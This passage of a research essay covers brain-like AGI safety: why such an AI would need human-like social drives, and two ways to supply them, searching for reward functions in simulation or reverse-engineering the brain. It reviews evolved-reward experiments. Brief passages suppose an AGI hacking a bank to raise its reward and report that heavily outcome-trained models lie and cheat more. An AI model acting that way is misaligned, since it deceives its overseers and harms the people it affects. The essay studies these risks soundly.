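# Two routes to social instincts for brain-like AGI: automated search and reverse-engineering the brain

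## Why a brain-like AI would need social drives, and two ways to supply them

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work) that would learn by principles similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed the idea in a series of online essays that first appeared in 2022. Such a system would keep learning for as long as it runs, and its motivations would grow out of a reward function, a piece of code that its designers have to write. The term doesn't imply a neuron-by-neuron copy of somebody's brain or a machine with human motivations. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, which programmers can fill with whatever they like. He argues that the wrong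 code there would produce a machine indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows the right code.

Most people care, at least some of the time, whether others suffer, and their brains have a reward function of their own. If engineers could give a machine the innate parts of that reward function, the machine might come to care about people in something like the way people do. They could try to find them by running many simulated lives under different candidate reward functions until social drives appear. Or they could work out how the human brain produces social drives and write the same mechanism in code.

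### Reward, and what an agent comes to want

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts itself so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. For an agent that plays Pac-Man, the designers might set a reward of 1 for each pellet and minus 100 for each collision with a ghost. The agent moves randomly at first, but after many games it avoids the ghosts, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. It is trained to maximize the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, so it will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. With a different reward function, the same learning algorithm produces a different agent, such as one that plays chess or Go.

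Some agents also learn a model of how their world works and use it to try out plans before they act. Byrnes thinks that the human brain runs a version of this "model-based" reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. A related existing program is Google DeepMind's MuZero, which taught itself board games and Atari games. Byrnes imagines setting MuZero's reward to zero at every step. MuZero picks moves by estimating how much reward each line of play will bring, so its estimates would also settle at zero, no move would rate higher than any other, and it would produce random moves forever. It would never develop any goals, including moral ones such as justice. An agent that also trained to predict its observations might learn an excellent model of its surroundings and still have no goal to use it for. Byrnes connects this with Hume's law, the thesis that facts about what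 is cannot by themselves yield a conclusion about what ought to be. He accepts the thesis but acknowledges that not everyone does.

The MuZero example shows that an agent needs some reward before it wants anything, but not that the reward must concern other people. An agent rewarded for a growing bank balance would often have good reason to keep its promises, since people stop dealing with a cheat. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that such an agent cooperates only when cooperating serves its goal, so if that is 95 percent of situations, it will behave well in those and badly in the other 5 percent. He gives the example of a man named Ahmed queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, and would join the queue if it already wanted some. It could also work out what Ahmed wants, but knowing this would not make it mind if Ahmed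 went without. Most people would also feel pity if Ahmed looked sad, or a pull toward doing as he does, and Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate drives.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, and places the human reward function in the latter. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. He holds that it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are random and useless early in life and become useful only as experience adjusts its connections. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature and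 hormones. It is largely innate, and Byrnes compares its contents to the dull, specific rules in tax software. One rule raises goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to underfeeding by producing a feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for finding food, and cutting back on growth and fertility.

The reward signal is among the outputs of this innate circuitry, and on Byrnes's account it is the main reason why a human cortex learns to do human things and a squirrel cortex learns to do squirrel things, although the two learn in roughly similar ways. The human brainstem might send a reward for high social status, the squirrel's for burying nuts in autumn. (He calls this version oversimplified.)

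The Steering Subsystem also needs its own sensory input. A mouse has to flee from a dark shape expanding overhead the first time it sees one, because such a shape is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex cannot trigger this reaction because it learns from scratch, so the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to expanding shapes. The superior colliculus, an older, innate visual area in the midbrain, provides the input instead. The same limit makes social drives hard to explain. Innate circuitry can react to a looming shape or a scream, but it is much less clear how it could react to "colleague" or "debt", concepts that the cortex forms years after birth. This is the symbol grounding problem, and Byrnes's proposed solution involves learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors.

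If he is right, every human motive originates in the Steering Subsystem, including the admirable ones. The desire for justice depends on more learning than the desire for food, but both begin with innate signals from that subsystem. Besides the argument from MuZero, he cites research on rodents, which has found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that drive parenting and sociability, just as others drive aggression. He expects the same of humans.

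Scientists disagree about the premise. Byrnes counts as allies the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and, probably, Jeff Hawkins, who also describes two brain systems. The likely opponents he names include Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex has innate specialised modules. Others think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, so that it can do useful things from the start. The dispute matters for both ways of supplying social drives because, if part of human sociability is innate to the cortex, a copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem would lack it, and a search that varied only the reward function could not find it.

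### What counts as a social instinct

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate reactions of the Steering Subsystem that contribute to human social behavior and moral intuitions. They include sympathy, guilt and the wish for others' approval, as well as jealousy and the enjoyment of a rival's bad luck.

A drive of this kind is a piece of circuitry, distinct from the concept that shares its name. When Byrnes writes of drives related to altruism, he means whatever circuitry makes people sometimes find helping rewarding in itself. That circuitry contains no definition of altruism, and we shouldn't expect one circuit for each English word. A programmer therefore cannot install the drive by writing out a definition, because somebody has to know the circuit's inputs, what it computes and its outputs.

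Byrnes doesn't think a machine would need such circuitry to be capable. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can master language, science and elaborate planning, and can correctly answer quiz questions about honor without any motive to act on the answers. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient with no amygdala all have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely. This evidence is suggestive, but some of it comes from personal acquaintance, and Byrnes himself says that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. The line between social and other drives is also blurry. Newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces, and Byrnes suspects that an AGI would need something similar early in training, or its curiosity might lead it to study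 the shapes of clouds forever. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that intelligence doesn't require kindness.

Developers in a hurry can therefore build a working machine without making it kind. Byrnes expects them to combine a brain-like learning algorithm with a curiosity drive and an obvious commercial reward, such as a rising bank balance. This would work well until the machine became capable enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank.

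### Social-instinct AGI and controlled AGI

Byrnes distinguishes two broad strategies for avoiding this. In the first, which he calls "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the machine should try to do, such as follow instructions or invent a better solar cell without side effects. They then choose the reward function and other tools to give it exactly that aim. Their confidence comes from knowing the machine's goals.

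In the "social-instinct AGI" approach, the designers' confidence in the AGI rests on knowing where its goals came from. They install innate drives modelled on those that sometimes lead humans to behave altruistically, give the AGI suitable experience, and let its particular goals develop. They would presumably leave out some human drives, such as the lust for power. The AGI needs both the drives and the experience. A wolf or chimpanzee raised by a loving family does not grow up to behave like a human, and Byrnes thinks the same would be true of an AGI without the innate drives that respond to such an upbringing.

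One argument for social-instinct AGI is that human beings exist, whereas nature offers no example of a controlled AGI. But the human example applies only in part, because a machine with an incomplete set of human drives, no human body, no human childhood and perhaps ten times as many virtual neurons would fall outside the range of human variation. Observations of people would therefore not settle how it would behave. Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both strategies and thinks a single machine could combine them.

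### Two loops, two routes

Search and reverse-engineering are two ways to get the drives that a social-instinct AGI needs. A simulated animal that forages for berries in a world with hawks can illustrate how a search could produce a drive. Its reward function gives it 1 for each berry and an adjustable number *w* for each moment spent near another animal. The animal lives for up to 10,000 steps and learns by reinforcement which behavior brings the most reward. One such lifetime, with the reward function held fixed, is the inner loop.

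The program places a hundred such animals in the world, each with its own value of *w*, and the hawks take mainly those that feed alone. At the end, the program ranks the animals by how long they lived, which is the measure of their fitness. It keeps the best twenty, copies them with small random changes to *w*, and starts a new generation of newborns that have learned nothing. This repeated cycle is the outer loop. Over many generations *w* will tend to rise, and the animals will keep company from early in life. They seek company because it is rewarding, not to escape hawks. An animal could hardly have learned about the danger for itself, since being caught would kill it. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* makes the same point about real brains, arguing that rewards for survival and reproduction would arrive too late to shape a young animal, so evolution built up intermediate rewards such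 as warmth, play and social bonding. Researchers call reward from such built-in drives intrinsic reward, to distinguish it from the outcome the outer loop selects for.

Let *R* be a reward function, *A*(*R*) the agent that results from a lifetime of learning under *R*, and *F* the fitness score. The outer loop searches for the *R* that maximizes *F*(*A*(*R*)). To test one candidate *R*, it must run at least one whole lifetime.

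(The words shift from author to author. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes calls the learning procedure of a Pac-Man agent the "outer" algorithm and the trained player the "inner" one. In the vocabulary used here, both belong to the inner loop.)

The search route uses the outer loop to discover social drives. Designers write the learning algorithm, build a virtual world in which many agents meet, and choose a fitness score. Simulated evolution, or another form of meta-learning (automated improvement of a learning process), then adjusts the reward function from one lifetime to the next. Designers hope that drives concerning other individuals will appear in a world where cooperation or the care of young affects fitness, and that they can transfer these drives to an AGI. They don't need to understand the drives beforehand, and may not understand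 them afterwards, because an evolved reward function can be a neural network with no readable rules. A more ambitious search would also have to discover the learning algorithm, entangled with the reward function. Byrnes considers that an unlikely path to AGI, but finds it quite plausible that developers will use automated search to tune a handful of settings in an algorithm that people wrote. The search for a reward function could be similarly small or large, adjusting anything from the single number *w* to many thousands of network weights.

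The reverse-engineering route copies the drives from the brain, where biological evolution has already carried out the search. Neuroscientists identify the cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem that take part in a social reaction, and work out what signals reach them, what the cells compute and where the result goes. Programmers then write code that computes the same thing. The 2021 essay compares a genome to the source code of a learning program, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and the thinking adult to the trained agent. In this route, engineers write the source code in place of evolution. They do not have to reproduce each neuron, and Byrnes doubts that they will recover every circuit. He suggests it is more realistic to hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four fifths of human social intuition and behavior.

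### Could imitation of human text make both routes unnecessary?

Today's large language models behave in a fairly human way, though nobody had to design a drive for kindness into them. A model first learns to predict the next piece of human-written text, then writes by the same prediction, so it picks up human courtesy and scruples along with grammar. Developers then refine its behavior with feedback and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. If an AGI could become decent in this way, there might be no need to supply it with social instincts.

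Byrnes agrees that current models are mostly nice and thinks it implausible that the niceness is a front. But in *Foom & Doom 2* he objects that brain-like AGI would lack the mechanism that produces it. When a language model predicts what a person would write, that prediction directly becomes its output. Brains can't turn predictions into actions this way, because hearing a word and moving the larynx to say it involve quite different signals. People imitate others when they want to, so a teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or drop it because someone she despises does. A brain-like AGI would likewise treat human behavior as information about humans, and whether it wanted to imitate that behavior would depend on its reward function.

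In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. The *Asterisk* essay, which is sympathetic to him, concedes that if sufficiently large language models are enough, his model of the brain offers little insight into AI safety.

A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that humans invent things by pursuing goals, and that social instincts keep most of them from doing so ruthlessly. A model that imitated people well enough, over long enough tasks, might acquire both the inventiveness and the restraint, so nobody would need to reverse-engineer the hypothalamus. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying a new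 branch of mathematics, but do not learn the general process that takes him from one to the other. He argues that a system must select ideas by their results to make open-ended progress, and that over time this selection would dilute whatever the model had absorbed from human text.

Part of this reply is now outdated. Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that models which draw their power mainly from imitation will never figure things out far beyond their human-made training data. By the end of that year, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, though reinforcement learning made up a growing share of their training. He can still defend a narrower claim, which nobody has tested, that millions of today's models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years would not build up science and industry from nothing as humans did.

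He also has a second argument, which progress in language models does not weaken. If someone does push them that far, he says, it will be through training that selects for success by any means available, and that training will make them ruthless again. He cites early signs of this in reports from heavy users that models with more of this training lie and cheat more than their predecessors did. Those reports are weak evidence for so broad a claim, but they are relevant to whether conduct learned from human text holds up under heavy training for results. If it does, an AGI that grows out of language models may never need social instincts from either route. If it doesn't, or if AGI comes from a design that never imitated text, someone will have to decide what goes into the reward function.

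## Simulations that search for reward functions, and what social drives they have found

Computer scientists have used simulated evolution to search for something like a reward function since at least 1991, when David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation of simple creatures on a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls, and carnivores that hunted them. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how they worked together. An evaluation network, which stayed fixed from birth, rated how good the creature's situation was. An action network chose the creature's moves and learned from these ratings, throughout life, which moves to repeat. Evolution set the starting state of both networks, so over generations it could change what the creatures found good as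 well as what they did by instinct.

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, nobody had to write a rule that food is good. They were studying how learning and evolution affect each other, and weren't looking for social drives. They also didn't give a general account of what a search for reward functions is meant to find.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied that account. The designer chooses a learning agent *A*, a set of reward functions to search through, a range of worlds that the agent might be born into, and a fitness score *F*. If *h* is the complete record of one lifetime under a reward function *R*, in a world drawn from that range, the problem is to find

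best *R* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

Here E is the average over all the worlds and over the chance events in each life. The earlier expression *F*(*A*(*R*)) is the same quantity for a single world. "Arg max" picks the reward function *R* with the highest average, and this *R* doesn't have to resemble *F*.

Because of the averaging, the reward function can only capture what the worlds have in common, such as the fact that food exists. The agent has to learn the rest, such as where the food is.

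One candidate in the set is the "fitness-based" reward function, which rewards the agent whenever its fitness goes up. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that the best reward function in the set can, by definition, never do worse than this one, and in their experiments many others did better.

In one of these experiments, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water, and these corners vary from world to world. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and a meal satisfies it for only one step. Water itself adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. The agent therefore has to keep walking between the two corners.

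Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of up to 75,000 steps. Each one assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four possible combinations of hunger and thirst. These were the numbers in the winner:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so it is worth roughly 0.4. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, so it is worth about 0.5. Drinking is therefore rewarded for its own sake, nearly as much as eating, although it doesn't directly increase fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a lot. If it were 0.4 per step instead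 of 0.04, a drink would be worth eight meals. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst stayed hydrated but didn't eat often enough.

A perfect learner wouldn't need the penalty, because it would work out that drinking makes eating possible. This agent uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The value of a meal spreads back through the table one step at a time, so the agent takes a long time to connect the meal with the drink that came before it. Rewarding the drink itself avoids this delay.

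By the same reasoning as for water, a search should find a social drive when company raises fitness, the reward functions in the set can refer to other individuals, and the agent has difficulty discovering the benefits of company from fitness alone. The last condition is a problem for anyone who wants to evolve drives for a very capable machine, because a better learner has less need of a built-in drive. A search that used such a learner might settle on a reward function with nothing social in it, and leave the agent to cooperate whenever it calculated that cooperation would benefit it.

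A second experiment produced something like play. Food was kept in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 per step, but by only 0.01 while a box was half open. Agents that learned with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they already knew how to get it. Singh and colleagues regard this as a simple form of intrinsic motivation. The experiment shows that a search can find a drive whose benefit comes much later. This search couldn't have found a social drive, because every agent lived alone.

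When only one agent learns, its world stays the same during the search, but in a population, each agent's fitness depends on what the others have learned to do, and their reward functions are evolving too. Abrantes and colleagues note that the evolution of rewards then has no clear fixed point. The best reward function for a social animal may depend on its companions' reward functions.

### Four ways to search

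Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward function on their list. For each one, their program drew a world at random, wiped the agent's memory, ran a whole lifetime and recorded the fitness, then averaged the results over many worlds. It also tried several learning rates and several amounts of random exploration, and kept the best result, so that a good reward function wouldn't score poorly because the learner was badly tuned. With 200 worlds per candidate, the box experiment needed 10.8 million lifetimes for each combination of these settings, even in a world of only 36 squares. Searching a large set of reward functions this way would take too much computation.

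Evolutionary selection, used in the earlier example of the animals and hawks, tests only a sample of the possible reward functions. It needs only the final score from each lifetime, so it works even when nobody knows how a small change in the reward would affect the outcome. The drawback is that a single score provides very little information from a whole lifetime.

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over small programs. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied it to the world of food and water. A candidate reward function might be "if thirsty, return −0.05, otherwise return −0.01". The search starts with random programs and scores each one by the average fitness of agents that use it as their reward function in a range of worlds. It then makes new programs from the high scorers, by changing an instruction or splicing in a piece of another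 program, and tests those in turn.

Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved programs beat the winner of the exhaustive search, because they could return any number and not just those on a fixed list. When Niekum also supplied the agent's position on the grid, the search lagged for about ten generations and then did slightly better. He went on to add two, and then four, useless inputs that were just random numbers. The search soon ignored them and slowed down relatively little. (Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, is the journal-length treatment of the method.)

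The search's ability to ignore noise is encouraging, because most of what a social animal perceives at any moment has nothing to do with its companions. But Niekum had already supplied the useful inputs, and the search only had to pick them out. A program of this kind can respond to another agent's distress only if distress is one of its inputs, so the search does not solve the symbol grounding problem.

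Both evolutionary methods learn from a lifetime only how well it went. A meta-gradient method also calculates how the result would have changed under a slightly different reward function. Suppose that the number θ measures how strongly an agent tends to seek company, that *w* is its reward for company, and that one step of learning raises θ by 0.1 × *w*. Suppose also that each unit of θ adds 5 to the agent's fitness. By the chain rule of calculus,

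d*F*/d*w* = d*F*/dθ × dθ/d*w* = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The result, 0.5, is the meta-gradient. It is positive, so the program raises *w* a little and runs the agent again. In a real agent, θ stands for thousands of numbers and learning takes thousands of steps, so the program has to trace the effect of *w* through all of them. But this calculation gives the direction in which to adjust every part of a complicated reward function at once, whereas an evolutionary search would have to try changes at random.

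Zeyu Zheng and colleagues used this method in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their reward function was a neural network, which they trained over many lifetimes in small grid worlds. Tracing the reward's effect through an entire life would have taken too much memory, so they cut the calculation short and used a learned estimate of how the rest of the life would go. New agents trained with this reward function explored early on and later returned to whatever had given the most reward. The same reward function also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm, which matters if researchers want to evolve a drive in one system and install it in another. These agents also lived alone. Another limitation is that the method improves a reward function in small steps, so it may never reach a very different one that works better.

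### Evolved altruism in two apple games

DeepMind's *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019; first circulated in 2018) is the study that comes closest to evolving a social drive. It describes two games in which groups of five players collect apples, worth 1 point each, for 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, played on a 25-by-18 grid, apples grow in a field and a separate reservoir gradually fills with waste. The dirtier the reservoir, the more slowly apples grow, and beyond a certain point none grow at all. Each game starts beyond that point, so somebody has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing, while the others wait for the apples. In Harvest, played on a 38-by-16 grid, new apples grow only near existing ones, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. Everyone would do better over the whole game if everyone held back, but each player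 gains by grabbing the nearest apple now. In both games, a player can also spend 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

Each player learns from the sum of its score in the game and an intrinsic reward that depends on how all five players have been doing. For each player, the program keeps a running total of recent points that shrinks by 2.5 percent at every step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. A tiny neural network, with two hidden units and fourteen adjustable numbers, turns the five totals into the intrinsic reward. Depending on those fourteen numbers, the others' success might raise a player's intrinsic reward, lower it, or have no effect on it.

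The inner loop was reinforcement learning by a population of 50 agents, with 500 games running at once. Each agent had a fairly small network for seeing and acting, including a memory of 128 units, and saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. In the outer loop, the program compared the agents' average game scores, replaced unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones, and made small random changes to the numbers in their reward networks. The copies also kept the originals' trained action networks, unlike newborn animals, which don't inherit what their parents have learned.

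Wang and colleagues varied how players were matched and whether they shared a reward network. Under random matching, any five players could play together. Under assortative matching, the program ranked players by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking counted the steps a player had spent cleaning, and in Harvest it favored players who had taken less than average. In another variant, the program kept the reward networks in a separate population and gave all five players in a game the same one. It scored each action network by its own player's points and the reward network by the whole group's points.

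The total points per game came out as follows. Wang and colleagues state exact levels only for agents with no reward network.

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

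The 400 points in Harvest are what the group gets when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible.

Random matching with individual reward networks is the most natural arrangement, but it failed because helping the group lowers a player's score relative to the others. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that a player who enjoys the others' success spends time cleaning. It misses out on 20 apples it could have picked, but its work gives all five players 10 more each. The group gains 30 apples, but the cleaner ends up 10 behind where it would have been, and the other four end up 10 ahead. Selection by individual score therefore removes the cleaner's reward network and keeps the others'. Evolutionary theory had predicted this result for populations that mix at random.

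Assortative matching changes the result because cleaners meet other cleaners. If all five clean, each loses 20 apples and gains 50. Sharing a reward network has a similar effect. No selfish reward network can exploit a generous one in the same game, and the group's score includes the 30 apples that the individual scores left out. Assortative matching achieved nothing without a reward network. Players who learned from apples alone presumably never learned to clean, because the benefit came too late and was spread too widely for them to connect it with cleaning.

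The evolved reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units ended up with almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that finding other players' rewards rewarding was enough in this game. In Harvest, both units stayed strong and had opposite effects, perhaps because players also had to react when somebody was taking too much. The researchers also tried a version in which the intrinsic reward depended on how well the other players expected to do. This version did better than having no reward network if the group shared the network, but it was less stable than the version based on recent points.

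The search found the strength and shape of a social drive, and found that different dilemmas call for different versions. The designers supplied most of the rest. They gave every agent an exact, continuous reading of how well the others were doing, which innate circuitry in a brain would somehow have to work out from faces and voices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents lack this information, and suggest replacing it with something like a smile or a frown. The designers also had to favor cooperation in the outer loop, through the matching rule or through a fitness score that counted the whole group's apples. It is much less surprising that a concern for the group's welfare evolves when the fitness score rewards that welfare. The evolved drive also did only about as well as one that an earlier DeepMind team wrote by hand, a dislike of unequal outcomes based on a formula from behavioral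 economics.

### Rewards weighted by kinship

In nature, relatives often live near each other, so kinship can partly replace a matching rule. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) puts kinship directly into the reward function. Each agent has a genotype, a string of symbols, and the relatedness *h* of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. When two agents interact, each receives its own payoff plus *h* times the other's.

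The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. There were 64 agents, one for each possible genotype, a string of six zeros and ones. Each agent played all the others and learned a separate habit for each opponent. It could tell its opponents apart but couldn't see their genotypes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for whom *h* was greater than *c*/*b*. For example, if helping costs 1 and gives 2, an agent helps those that share more than half of its symbols. This matches Hamilton's rule, a principle from evolutionary biology. When each agent received only its own payoff, none of them cooperated.

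This result follows from the reward function by arithmetic, so it is less impressive than it may sound. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating changes an agent's reward by *h* × *b* − *c*, so any competent learner will cooperate when that number is positive and refuse when it is negative. The experiment confirms that simple Q-learners can learn this separately for each opponent. The designers built in the social drive, and the experiment has no outer loop that could change it, since the agents don't reproduce and their genotypes stay fixed.

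A second experiment tested agents that couldn't tell their opponents apart. It had eight communities of eight agents, with one genotype per community, and each agent had links to about nine others. Agents cooperated more when few links ran between communities, so that they mostly met relatives. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move on to Neural MMO, a large survival game in which agents forage, fight and, in the planned version, have mutated offspring. They hope more complex alliances will appear there, such as an agent that mediates between two hostile groups because it is related to both.

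Abrantes and colleagues had proposed a similar reward in 2020, for worlds in which agents reproduce and die. Their agents receive reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including the copies that their relatives carry. This reward is always aligned with evolutionary success, so lifetime learning can replace the compute-intensive outer loop of evolution. It works only in a simulation, where a program can count every agent's genes.

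The approach is ingenious, but it removes the step that matters for social-instinct AGI, the evolution of social feelings. Evolution gave people pity, affection, shame and other feelings rather than a direct count of their gene copies. These feelings served their genes well enough in the past and now extend to strangers, pets and characters in novels. An agent rewarded directly for copies of its genes has no such feelings, and no reason to be kind to anyone whose genotype doesn't match its own.

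### Rewards that parents revise

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, wanted reward functions that adapt without an explicit fitness score. He built a three-dimensional world with gravity and collisions, and began each run with 100 plants and 100 round creatures called Ents. An Ent lives for up to 200 simulated seconds, or 10,000 steps, and a run lasts up to a million steps. The Ents share a single neural network that chooses their actions and keeps learning from all their experiences.

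An Ent's reward has seven parts. Three concern eating, having offspring and pain, and the other four concern "currencies" that Ents can acquire and give to each other. The currencies are food they process themselves, a free service comparable to grooming, a reusable skill, and coins. Bailey set the starting values by trial and error, for instance 1 for an offspring and 0.3 for a coin, and only the value for pain stays fixed.

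The rest can change when an Ent becomes a mother. She has inherited an expectation of how much reward of each kind she should have collected by her age. If she has collected more of one kind than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher value for that kind and a higher expectation of it. If she has collected less, both go down. Bailey calls this procedure RULE, short for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. RULE doesn't just amplify whatever Ents already do, because Ents with harmful habits leave fewer offspring and their revisions therefore count for less in the population. Bailey compares the outcome to a majority vote.

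Bailey tested this with coins, which are useless to the Ents and take time to collect. At 50 or more coins every ten seconds, Ents with fixed rewards spent so much time collecting them that the population always died out. In the main experiment, he gradually raised the supply from 10 to well past 50. Every population with fixed rewards collapsed, even when its members went on learning. With RULE switched on, 83 percent of the populations survived the faster increase and 80 percent survived the slower one, and the value of a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. When he changed the coins into "vitamins" that supplied energy and fertility, the vitamins' value rose to the maximum of 1, while the value of eating fell.

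The method has limits. When the Ents' bodily traits also evolved, all 12 populations died out under the faster increase. Replacing the coins with a strong poison also killed every population, because the Ents started with a strong taste for it and couldn't lose that taste in time.

RULE adjusted drives that Bailey had put in by hand but didn't produce new ones. No part of the reward function depended on how another Ent was doing, so RULE could not have produced a wish to help. Ents could give each other things and send two kinds of signal, and they did both, but Bailey found no consistent trend in either and concluded that neither was important for survival. The study does show that a population can unlearn a harmful desire without an outside judge, if the desire is already a term in the reward function.

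### Evolution without any reward

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute went further and removed the reward function (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*). Agents in their simulation need water, energy and "biomass", a material that makes up every body and whose total amount never changes. An agent that has gathered enough can have a child, which receives some of its parent's resources and a slightly mutated copy of its neural network. Agents don't learn during their lives, so there is no inner loop. Selection needs no fitness score, because the networks of agents that survive and reproduce become more common.

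The worlds are much larger than those in the other studies. The biggest has more than a million squares, and populations exceeded 60,000. The agents are simple, each with a network that has between 10,000 and 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. A run of two million steps in the largest world takes about ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

In one experiment, on a simulated beach, agents that wandered inland got lost and died, and their biomass piled up on land until the population in the water began to dwindle. In some runs, agents then evolved to walk inland, feed on the remains and return to the water. When agents had a built-in compass, this happened in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, and less reliably in smaller worlds. Without a compass, it happened in only one of four runs even in the largest world.

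The experiment most relevant to social instincts let agents attack each other and eat what the victims left behind. Agents that could see the squares around them attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75 percent of their attacks killed. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialized predation. Sighted agents almost never gathered in dense clusters, as blind ones sometimes did, so they may also have evolved to avoid each other.

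These are innate reactions to other individuals, and nobody wrote them into a reward, a matching rule or a score. In that sense they are a better example of discovery than anything in the apple games. They are also entirely hostile, which is unsurprising because attacking was the agents' only action besides resting, moving, eating and reproducing. An agent couldn't feed or warn a neighbor, and what a parent gave its child was transferred automatically at birth. Each child appeared right behind its parent and inherited a similar, visible color. These conditions might favor kindness to relatives, but the agents had hardly any way to be kind except by not attacking.

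Even if kindness had evolved in these agents, it would have been hard to transfer to a brain-like AGI. Their networks turn sensations directly into actions, with no separate drives, so an engineer would have no reward function to copy.

Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that the team wants to find out what a world and its inhabitants must have for particular behaviors to appear, not to offer a new way to engineer AI in the near term. His group is now spreading the simulation over many processors to make it even larger. He would like to see something as clever as an octopus or a bird evolve, but he doesn't yet know whether that would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

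## What a search for social instincts would cost in computation

The simulations described so far were feasible because their agents were simple, and those in the largest worlds didn't learn at all. A search for drives to put into a brain-like AGI would have to test each candidate reward function on agents that learn, perhaps as much as a person does. This computation is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The best-known estimates are for intelligence, not social instincts, but they cover the same two loops.

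### One lifetime and all of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated computing power as the main bottleneck and looked for biological quantities, or "anchors", that might indicate how much would be needed to train such an AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains how she built the anchors.

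Her lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a childhood at about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2019 that much computation cost roughly $10 million. She then multiplied by about 1,000, partly because existing AI models needed far more data than a person sees, and partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

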